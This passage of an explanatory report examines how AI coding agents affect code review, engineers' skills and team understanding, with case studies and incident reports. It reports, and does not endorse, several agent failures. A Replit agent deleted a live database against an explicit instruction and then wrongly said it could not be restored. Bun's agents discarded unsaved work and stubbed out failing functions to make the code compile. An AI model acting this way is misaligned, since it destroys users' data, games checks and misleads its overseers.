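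Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except for those linked to two elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to practise more. AI may also not be the cause of the slower improvement, since people who were losing interest in getting better may have turned to it.

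No study cited here follows experienced engineers for years to see whether they lose skills they once had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is hard to answer. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale, and usage records, which cover huge numbers of people, show only what they produce with AI.

### Code that nobody on the team understands

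Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, defines *cognitive debt* as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system over time (*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, 2026). It can affect even teams of skilled engineers. Unlike technical debt, it isn't in the code, so a team can have clean code and still be afraid to change it.

Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

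Storey admits that nobody has ever understood the whole of a large system, and that developers copied answers from Stack Overflow without understanding them long before AI. In Storey's view, a team needs only enough shared knowledge to make changes safely, but the gap between the code and the team's understanding of it can now grow faster. People who write code themselves, even badly, form some idea of how it works. Spinellis adds in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that an unaided engineer has to understand unfamiliar code before making progress on it, and AI removes that barrier.

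The student team's experience doesn't establish that AI caused its problems, because student projects also fell apart before AI and Storey gives no comparison with teams that worked without it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, some of whom described similar trouble, including harder debugging and a reluctance to touch code they no longer trusted. But the number of these sources peaked in the month after Storey's first blog post on the subject, so many are probably not independent.

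The best measurement so far is an experiment on individuals. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short Java program by hand, write another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participants to find the faults without help. Participants did not know beforehand that they would be asked to do this.

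| Code | Average time to write | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved people ten minutes of writing code and added only half a minute to their search for faults, but they missed 20% of the faults, compared with 11.5% without AI. Those who copied more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts found faults more slowly.

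Using planted faults probably overstates how well people find faults in code they wrote by hand. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps when someone later breaks working code, but not when the fault was there from the beginning, and authors can easily overlook their own mistaken assumptions.

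A colleague who reviews a pull request is usually seeing the code for the first time, but when AI wrote it, there is no longer an author who knows it better. Oertel and colleagues tested only short programs and a chat tool, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks. The researchers also cite an experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent remembered much less of their code, and were much less able to explain its purpose, than those who used a chatbot.

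### Why better tools can get less attention

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) separates skill decay from two failures of attention. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's output without verifying it, and *complacency* is becoming less vigilant while monitoring it. Both get more tempting as the system improves.

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured. A team reviews 1,000 changes. At first one in five is faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. With a better agent only one in 100 is faulty, but reviewers have become used to good code and catch only 30% of the faults.

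| | Earlier agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 200 | 10 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 160 | 3 |
| Faults that get through | 40 | 7 |

Reviewers used to find a fault in about one in six changes and now find one in every 333, so they would understandably read less carefully. Even so, the number of faults that get through falls by more than four-fifths. The team would be worse off only if it merged nearly six times as many changes, or if the remaining faults did nearly six times as much damage on average. The second possibility matters because a better agent may eliminate obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones.

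Reading less carefully may even be sensible. If reviewers still caught 80% of faults, two would get through instead of seven. But if this took ten more minutes per change, the team would spend about 167 hours to catch five more faults, or 33 hours for each. That is far too long for a misaligned button but well worth it for an error that charges customers twice. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a post from the software training company Three Dots Labs, describes this approach. Its author often leaves AI-written interface code unread if it looks right and works, but insists on reading critical code.

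Reviewers don't always choose so deliberately. The programmer Simon Willison used to commit only code that he could explain to someone else. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* reports that about a year later, Willison wrote that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production systems, because agents had become more reliable. Code that looks polished can also get less scrutiny. One engineer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues described looking at polished AI-assisted code and feeling that it "seems fine".

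### Stated distrust and actual checking

In a 2026 survey by Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing. If the same developers answered both questions, at least 48% of them did not fully trust the code but sometimes committed it unchecked.

Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in this gap. The two questions also set very different standards. An engineer who thinks AI code is right 99% of the time and skips the check on a single trivial change would still report not fully trusting the code and not always checking it. The answers could therefore reflect sensible behaviour as well as carelessness.

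Oertel and colleagues compared what participants said with screen recordings of their work. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. The recordings showed no clear difference in how people tested AI-assisted code and code they had written by hand. Participants had saved ten minutes by using the AI and knew the resulting code less well, but they did not use that time to check it more.

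There is less evidence about reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers were given AI-written reviews. The AI comments drew their attention to particular places, and they found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't increase. They also didn't save time or feel more confident. This suggests that a tool can steer reviewers towards minor problems, but not that it makes them miss serious ones they would otherwise have caught.

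*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines than in early 2024. It treats this as a possible sign of declining attention. But the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, so an unchanged number of comments would have meant about 65% fewer per line. Comments also declined on pull requests with no trace of AI, which is better explained by overloaded reviewers than by misplaced trust in a tool. The silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues followed could have either cause.

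### Whether people who stop writing get worse at reviewing

Many engineers believe that review skill depends on writing code. Loop of Thought's *AI Code Reviews Are Making Senior Engineers Worse* argues that busy senior engineers begin to trust a tool that is usually right and read closely only when something seems off. In this account, they lose their sense for problems through disuse and stop writing the most important comments, such as a warning that a correct change will make the next feature painful to build.

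*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses engineers' online comments to develop a theory of a similar loop, in which large volumes of AI code lead to shallow reviews. Reviewers then learn little about the codebase, so their later reviews are worse. Other comments in the collection express the opposite view, that reading agents' code trains people to spot subtle bugs and that AI help with reviewing makes them better reviewers.

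Both views are plausible because reviewing code is also practice. An engineer who reviews 20 changes a week may keep the relevant skills without writing much code if they trace what each change does, but probably won't if they only check that the tests pass.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, fatigue and skill development among reviewers of AI pull requests as subjects for future research. The nearest evidence is Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors, a skill reviewers need, but it comes from one hour of work with a new library. It supports the claim that people learn to find errors partly by making and fixing their own. It doesn't show whether an engineer with 15 years of experience forgets how to find them.

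### Compilers, explanations and what engineers still need to know

Programmers have given up skills before. Early programmers wrote the instructions that a processor carries out. Compilers now produce those instructions from more readable code, and few people can write them by hand or need to. Remembering exact syntax may also become a skill that few programmers need. Shen and Tamkin excluded questions about writing code from their quiz, partly because an AI tool can easily correct syntax errors.

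The comparison with compilers is weaker for deciding whether a program does the right thing. A compiler translates precise code by fixed rules, whereas an agent works from a request in ordinary language, which usually leaves gaps. For example, a request to make the shop accept 29 February doesn't specify when a yearly delivery starting that day should arrive in 2027. The agent may choose 28 February or 1 March without mentioning it. A better agent might ask, but someone would still have to understand the question and know what the shop has promised its customers.

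Agents can also explain code much better than compilers can. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that agents should help developers learn as they work. Tavantzis and colleagues describe a setup in which an agent quizzes developers about its code and blocks the commit until they can explain it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who asked for explanations did well on the study's quiz, though there were only five of them. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) accepts that deliberate use of AI may make the thinking behind software more visible.

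An explanation helps less when the agent has misunderstood the problem. If it wrote a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may explain that rule clearly and confidently, and the reader will understand the function without knowing that it is wrong about 2100. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand more than it does and make that gap harder to notice. Asking a different model, or having the agent argue against its own solution, should catch some of these errors, but someone has to judge the answers when they conflict.

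The case for letting old skills go is therefore strongest where engineers have exact requirements and thorough tests that can show the code meets them. Elsewhere, the skills most worth keeping are diagnosis and knowledge of the specific system, and agents can help engineers acquire both if the engineers make the effort. Today's results can't show how much depends on that effort, because most of the senior engineers who review agents' code learned to program without agents, so the fairly stable revert rates and bug counts of the past two years partly reflect skills they built by hand. Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated systems.

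## Case reports: large rewrites, small teams and failures

Several companies have each described how they used agents on one large project. These accounts can show details that averages over hundreds of firms leave out, such as who supervised the agents, how the result was checked and what went wrong.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which engineers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program wastes memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically and rejects most code that would misuse it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

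Sumner, the only supervisor, first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and saved the answers as a guide for the agents. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors (places where the code broke Rust's rules), which up to 64 agents worked through in parallel. They then ran Bun's tests and fixed failures until all the tests passed on six platforms.

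One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the two versions, and read a lot of the code. But the final pull request added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading 64 lines a minute, day and night. Sumner therefore mostly supervised the process that produced the code.

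The tests were probably the most important safeguard. They are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, the test suite had more than 60,000 tests, containing about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests.

About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that hide or discard unsaved work. Later, when Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

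The finished port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in development but failed for users. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

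The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, excluding Sumner's time and the security reviews that followed. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. That comes to $900,000 at $300,000 per engineer, the figure The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* assumes for an older project. In that project, around ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript. But Sumner also says the team would never have done the port by hand, so the money paid for an additional project instead of replacing a more expensive one.

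Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work, so this is a company's account of its own product. Outsiders can check some of it, however. Willison searched a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. The port clearly works at a large scale. It will take longer to find out whether it is easier to maintain, especially as about 4% of the code is still in sections where Rust's memory checks do not fully apply.

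### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub moved more slowly in rewriting the runtime, the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the move from TypeScript to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The old and new parts ran together, so GitHub could keep publishing releases. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two languages. But it lets engineers find a fault while the rest of the program is still in its old, familiar form.

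Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. But people also reviewed the changes, and the review alone could have occupied several of them.

The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust, or about 6,250 per pull request if those 128 contained all of it. That average is about 100 times the median at the company He and colleagues followed. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all carefully once would take 2,000 hours, or three to four people working full time for 14.5 weeks. Either GitHub spent much more on people than you would expect from the $120,000, or reviewers relied on the tests for much of the code.

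Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. GitHub sells the agent that did the work, but the claim fits Sumner's account. Jaloza (2026) describes in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* how Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since moved another product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

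### Why rewrites suit agents

Most programming requires someone to decide what the program should do, but in a rewrite the old program already defines most of that. It can serve as what software testers call an *oracle*, a source of correct answers. If the online shop wanted its delivery-date function in another language, an agent could run the old and new versions on every date for the next 200 years and investigate each difference. The shop wouldn't have to decide its existing rules again, such as whether it delivers on 29 February.

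Rewrites are also easy to divide into small tasks. An agent can translate one file without knowing much about the other 1,447, and each error in a list of 16,000 compiler errors is a small task whose completion a computer can confirm. People therefore have to check less of the routine work, and the need for human checking is the main limit on agents elsewhere.

But an oracle preserves old mistakes. If the shop's function treats 2100 as a leap year, a faithful translation will too, and the comparison will find no difference. Bun's agents copied an error from Zig that could make the program try to write just past the end of a list. Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to test, which is why they missed the filename limit.

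Engineers can also use agents to rewrite someone else's program. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* summarises a February 2026 post about vinext, a new version of the web framework Next.js. One engineer built it with an agent in about a week, for roughly $1,100 in tokens, and it covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. According to the post, four conditions made this possible, including a thoroughly documented target, and the method works much less well if any of them is missing.

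Many old business systems would fail that condition. Bun had its creator as supervisor and a test suite that did not depend on the old language, while a 30-year-old payment system may have few tests and nobody left who knows why it rounds a certain fee down. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's C and C++ code by 2030. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines within months, and expresses concern that board members in government and finance will want to believe it.

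### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer built a digital signature service for people without an account. The bank had planned the work for four people over 18 weeks, and the engineer finished in nine weeks. This was new software, but it had to work with the bank's existing systems and meet financial regulations.

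The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank. Of the several agents the engineer used, one helped write requirements and another turned them into detailed specifications, including the tests each feature had to pass and the files an agent must not touch. The engineer closely supervised an agent that wrote the business rules and let another work alone on standard parts such as message queues.

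Automated checks blocked any feature with less than 90% test coverage, a failed test or a security problem. An accessibility specialist also approved each feature, and a human reviewer tested it before release, so this was not quite a one-person team. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that all 113 integration tests passed, but that result was almost guaranteed because no feature could go live until they did. The defect count is more informative. Reviewers found only one defect after the automated checks, an accessibility problem, and none appeared after release.

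The reported savings are hard to interpret. The bank scores each piece of work in complexity points, and Vilas Boas and colleagues say that effort per point fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2. They call this a 51% reduction, but it is 75%. The 2.2 also looks like a mixed-up unit, because the same paper reports 2.2 points per hour, or 0.46 hours per point. At 2.2 hours per point, the project's 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours, which is more than the 1,512 hours in nine weeks, including nights. The table compares the possible readings.

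| Comparison | Before | With agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per point, as stated | 8.93 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Hours per point, from points per hour | 8.93 | 0.46 | 95% |
| Person-weeks, against the plan | 72 | 9 | 88% |
| Person-weeks, against the old team's pace | 48–60 | 9 | 81–85% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. It uses the old team's record of four to five features in 12 weeks. At that pace, the five features would have taken 12 to 15 weeks instead of the planned 18. The saving is still very large, but the features may have been easier than earlier ones, and the nine person-weeks don't include the time of the people who tested and approved the work. The engineer who did the work also co-wrote the paper, and no outside auditor checked the figures.

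Vague specifications produced unusable code, and the most common cause of rework was an undocumented rule in one of the bank's older systems. The engineer's output rose, but work still took 15 to 20 days to reach release because it had to wait for approvals and handoffs.

The bank ended up with a service that only one person fully understood, an extreme case of the cognitive debt that Storey describes. Vilas Boas and colleagues found that detailed specifications made it easier for someone else to take over. They suspect, but have not tested, that two engineers who check each other's work, with part-time help from a product strategist, would work better.

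### What Anthropic's 90% figure measures

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own tools. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October 2026 filing for a share offering, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The filing also reports that engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, up from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025.

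Anthropic probably did not make the numbers up, because a company can face legal action over false statements in such a filing. But Montoro notes that the filing does not define a contribution, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of them, the engineer would still be writing 450 lines by hand, far more than before agents. If the engineer still wrote 100, Claude's share would be about 98%. "Over 90%" may mean 98%, or the filing may measure contributions by something other than volume.

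Neither number measures the value of the code. Bun's port added a million lines but was meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged. The share of code an agent wrote is also weak evidence of who made the decisions. If an engineer spends a week working out why some customers are charged twice and then asks an agent for the three-line fix, the agent will have written 100% of the code.

Anthropic's estimates of Claude's contribution depend heavily on what is measured. *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Claude does 26% of the work of developing the company's new models, up from almost nothing seven months earlier, in February. That is far below the share of code it writes, because developing a model also involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

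The people who remain responsible for the code can't read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. Hiring managers at the company now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to implement a design.

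### A deleted database and a disputed outage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Fortune covered the incident, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable.

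The agent's role is therefore not in dispute, but its access to the live database mattered as much as its mistake. The ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and promising a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

The cause of an outage at Amazon is more contested. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the interruption affected a single service, a tool for examining cloud costs, in one region. It blamed user error, because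 the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Afterwards it required a second person's review for access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent initiated it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to stress the permissions, but its remedy would also have helped against a careless engineer. Sumner's agents also ran destructive commands, but on a machine set aside for the port, where the damage was little more than lost time.

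In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon note had listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents at the company's online shop. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for such changes, the newspaper reported. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer in that incident had followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal page.

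### Advertised successes and hidden failures

The Bun case alone shows that agents can translate half a million lines of working software. A single failure can also disprove a claim, such as that a written instruction is enough to protect a live database. In both kinds of case, other teams can learn more from how the agents were checked than from the headline numbers.

Case reports can't show how often such projects succeed, because companies choose which ones to describe. Suppose 100 companies attempt a large rewrite with agents and 30 succeed. If 20 of those 30 write about it and two of the 70 that fail do, readers will see 20 successes in 22 reports, or 91%, when the true rate is 30%. The companies behind the Bun and GitHub ports also had an unusual reason to publish, because they sell the tools they used.

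Failures also reach the public selectively, which can make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. A company can usually keep a small outage to itself, or describe it without mentioning an agent. But an outage becomes much more newsworthy when the press learns that an agent was involved. Suppose half of a company's changes are AI-assisted, and they cause ten of its 40 outages in a year. AI-assisted changes would then cause outages at a third of the rate of the others, yet newspapers might report only the ten involving AI.

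## Ways of organising review, and the evidence for each

Amazon responded to an outage by requiring more human review, while Sumner relied mostly on agents that checked other agents' work. Kaia Newman and three co-authors asked reviewers what helps and published the answers in November 2026 in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

The paper draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most chosen for their heavy review load, and a survey of 2,590 others in July and August. It does not name the company, but all four authors worked at Microsoft, one as an intern. About 9% of the people emailed about the survey responded, and those fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Most of the comparisons in this table are based on roughly 250 to 320 people each, because the survey divided its questions among respondents.

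| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I find it harder to keep up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| The change is too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacks context I need | 20% | 47% |

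The shift to design and intent is only partly an improvement. Some interviewees could leave small errors to AI tools and think about the design, while others looked mainly at the design because they no longer had time for the rest. In the survey, 44% said code authors discuss design with them less before opening a pull request, and 20% disagreed. Some of the design review therefore replaces conversations that used to happen before the pull request.

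The last two rows can both be true, because an agent can write a clear description of a change that the author doesn't understand. Interviewees complained about authors who had not looked at their own code, and about having to coach an agent when the author only passed messages along.

Most respondents (82%) had used AI for review themselves. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But none of four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews, and people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty. They may have turned to AI because they had the most to review, so the tools may still help, but the result suggests that buying them is not enough for reviewers to keep up.

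Newman and colleagues then asked which practices respondents had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table shows ten of the 14 practices.

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
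| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| Better routing of changes to reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| Limits on the size or complexity of a change | 18% | 11% |
| More money or formal teams for review | 19% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings about review culture | 22% | 3% |

This ranking measures the practices' popularity, not their effectiveness. It also probably favours common practices over rare ones such as size limits, which do well considering how few people had seen them. The top two practices both move work from the reviewer to the author, which people answering as reviewers would naturally like.

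### Authors check and explain their changes first

An author knows what a change is for and can fix a fault without waiting for anyone. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found faults faster and more often in programs they had written with AI than in programs they had never seen. An author who used AI can therefore be a better first reviewer than a colleague. This advantage may shrink when an agent writes the whole change and the author has read none of it.

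A good explanation also tells the reviewer where to look. For the leap-year fix, the author might write that the gift vouchers use the same function, that the voucher tests pass, and that nobody has decided when a yearly delivery starting on 29 February should arrive in other years. One engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks for a plan of this kind with every change. The manager also expects authors to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, and later runs it again to see whether they did.

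The main objection is that authors can hand this step to an agent too, or skip it, as about half the developers in Sonar's survey sometimes do. Written explanations are also weaker evidence of understanding than they used to be. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of 911 developers said they always described their changes in detail. With agents, authors can now produce such descriptions with almost no effort, so a reviewer may learn more by asking the author a question that the description doesn't answer.

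Having authors check their own code before review may not save the team time overall, since an author might spend 15 minutes to save a reviewer 15. But the author also decides whether to open the pull request, and will probably open fewer careless ones if each takes 15 minutes to check. No experiment cited here has tested this, so the case for the most popular practice rests on opinion and plausible reasoning.

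### Smaller changes

Advice to keep pull requests small long predates coding agents, which have made it harder to follow. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, report that pull requests at Salesforce regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest ones levelled off or even fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with the changes.

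Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. Lines in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines got a quarter as much attention as lines in medium-sized ones. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people about a change before they approve it, so it benefits from this finding. Large changes also tend to contain generated files and repeated edits that need little reading, which would explain part of the gap.

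Splitting a change can make review take longer, because the reviewer may have to get back into the subject for each part. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to do that and then reads ten lines a minute, one change of 600 lines takes 70 minutes, while six changes of 100 lines, read on different days, take 120 minutes. The extra 50 minutes are worthwhile only if the reviewer finds more faults.

Splitting a change can also hide some faults. A pull request that alters the shop's date function and another that alters its vouchers may each look correct and fail only when both are merged. One interviewee's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could tell what merging one of them would do.

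Salesforce kept large changes but altered how reviewers see them. Its internal tool, Prizm, groups the edits in a pull request by purpose, so that a new button and the server code behind it appear together even if they are in distant files. Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures on whether reviewers who use it catch more faults.

### Automated review before human review

People are poor at noticing mechanical problems such as missing tests. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude derive 57 checks from 4,176 review comments and summaries by 12 reviewers on an open-source team. Claude then applied these checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests. More than half failed at least one check, and Claude found about 700 problems in total.

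Human reviewers and the team's existing AI tools had raised 29% of those problems. They caught 75% of the ones that needed judgement, but 10% of those that a script could have found. The median reviewer raised about 20% of the problems in the changes they reviewed. In 65 cases, someone who had flagged a problem in one pull request let the same problem through in another.

This is a good case for having software review code first, but most of the missed problems seemed to do little harm. Of the 345 that Claude could trace, 20 were in lines that a later bug fix touched, compared with about 17 expected for the same amount of other new code. The follow-up lasted at most six weeks and could not detect code that is merely hard to change. Still, an automated reviewer that flagged all 345 would have given the team a lot of work and perhaps prevented a handful of bugs.

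Developers act on many AI comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three tools in 341 Python repositories. The share of comments marked as resolved was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

The mix of comments explains some of the difference in these rates, so they don't show that Copilot is the best reviewer. Nearly nine in ten of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about faults in how the code works, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's suggested better documentation or another way of writing the code. Across the study, developers accepted about 74% of comments on maintainability and 67% of those on faults.

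"Resolved" is also a loose measure of usefulness, because a developer can close a thread after deciding that the comment is wrong, or accept the advice without marking the comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. The developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them, said the code was that way on purpose in another 112, and said the tool was mistaken in 67.

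Engineers accepted 75.5% of comments that included replacement code, against 64.6% of those without. They can apply such a suggestion with one click, which may make it more useful or only easier to accept without careful checking.

Acceptance rates do not measure the problems a tool misses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed something important at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had reviewed too little themselves after relying on AI.

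### When the same model writes and checks

The engineering publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, in VentureBeat). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated review and could benefit if this finding leads worried customers to buy an independent reviewer.

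The worry is still reasonable, because a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write that rule into the shop's code and then approve it. Suppose an agent gets the task wrong in five of every 100 changes, and an AI reviewer normally catches four of those five, so one faulty change gets through. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent half the time, and misses the fault whenever it does, three get through.

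In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. That protects against false alarms, but not against faults that both the writing agent and the reviewing agent missed.

Teams can reduce the overlap between the faults that the writing model and the reviewing model miss. Sumner's reviewing agents did not see the writing agent's reasoning, so they could not just accept its argument. A different model may miss different faults, and a reviewer that works from the original request can notice when the code does something other than what was asked. Respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues rated running several passes or several agents as one of the most helpful ways to use AI review, though interviewees said the agents sometimes caught the same issues. None of these studies measured how often two models miss the same fault, which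 a team would need to know to decide whether a second model is worth paying for.

### Sorting changes by risk

A team that can't review every change can try to focus on the most important ones. Meta built a system called RADAR for this after the number of changes per developer grew by 51% in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR decides which changes can merge without a reviewer.

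RADAR first checks where a change comes from. Human authors must have a suitable role and be in an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond when something breaks. Each type of task that Meta's coding agent performs, such as removing unused code, must have a 60-day record with no serious incidents and few reverts. A person always reviews changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial-reporting law.

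Next, a model that predicts incidents ranks the change by risk. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes continue. The limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for types of agent task with a good record, which are narrower and more repetitive than most human work. A language model then reviews the code. The change passes this step only if the model puts every edit in a safe category, such as added tests or better error handling, and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10.

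When an AI-written change passes, it merges after a delay during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can merge a passing change at once and have a colleague review it later, or skip that review if the change meets stricter conditions.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues say this is not a causal estimate, and selecting lower-risk changes could by itself produce a large gap. They give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes, even without any review.

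The rates also count every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. There is better evidence in a footnote, where experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The experts worked for Meta and already knew that the changes had caused incidents, but they did address the relevant question of whether human review would have done better than RADAR.

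Meta later raised the share of changes that could pass the risk score from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer. However, they give revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes together, so readers can't check whether the newly admitted changes were as safe as the rest.

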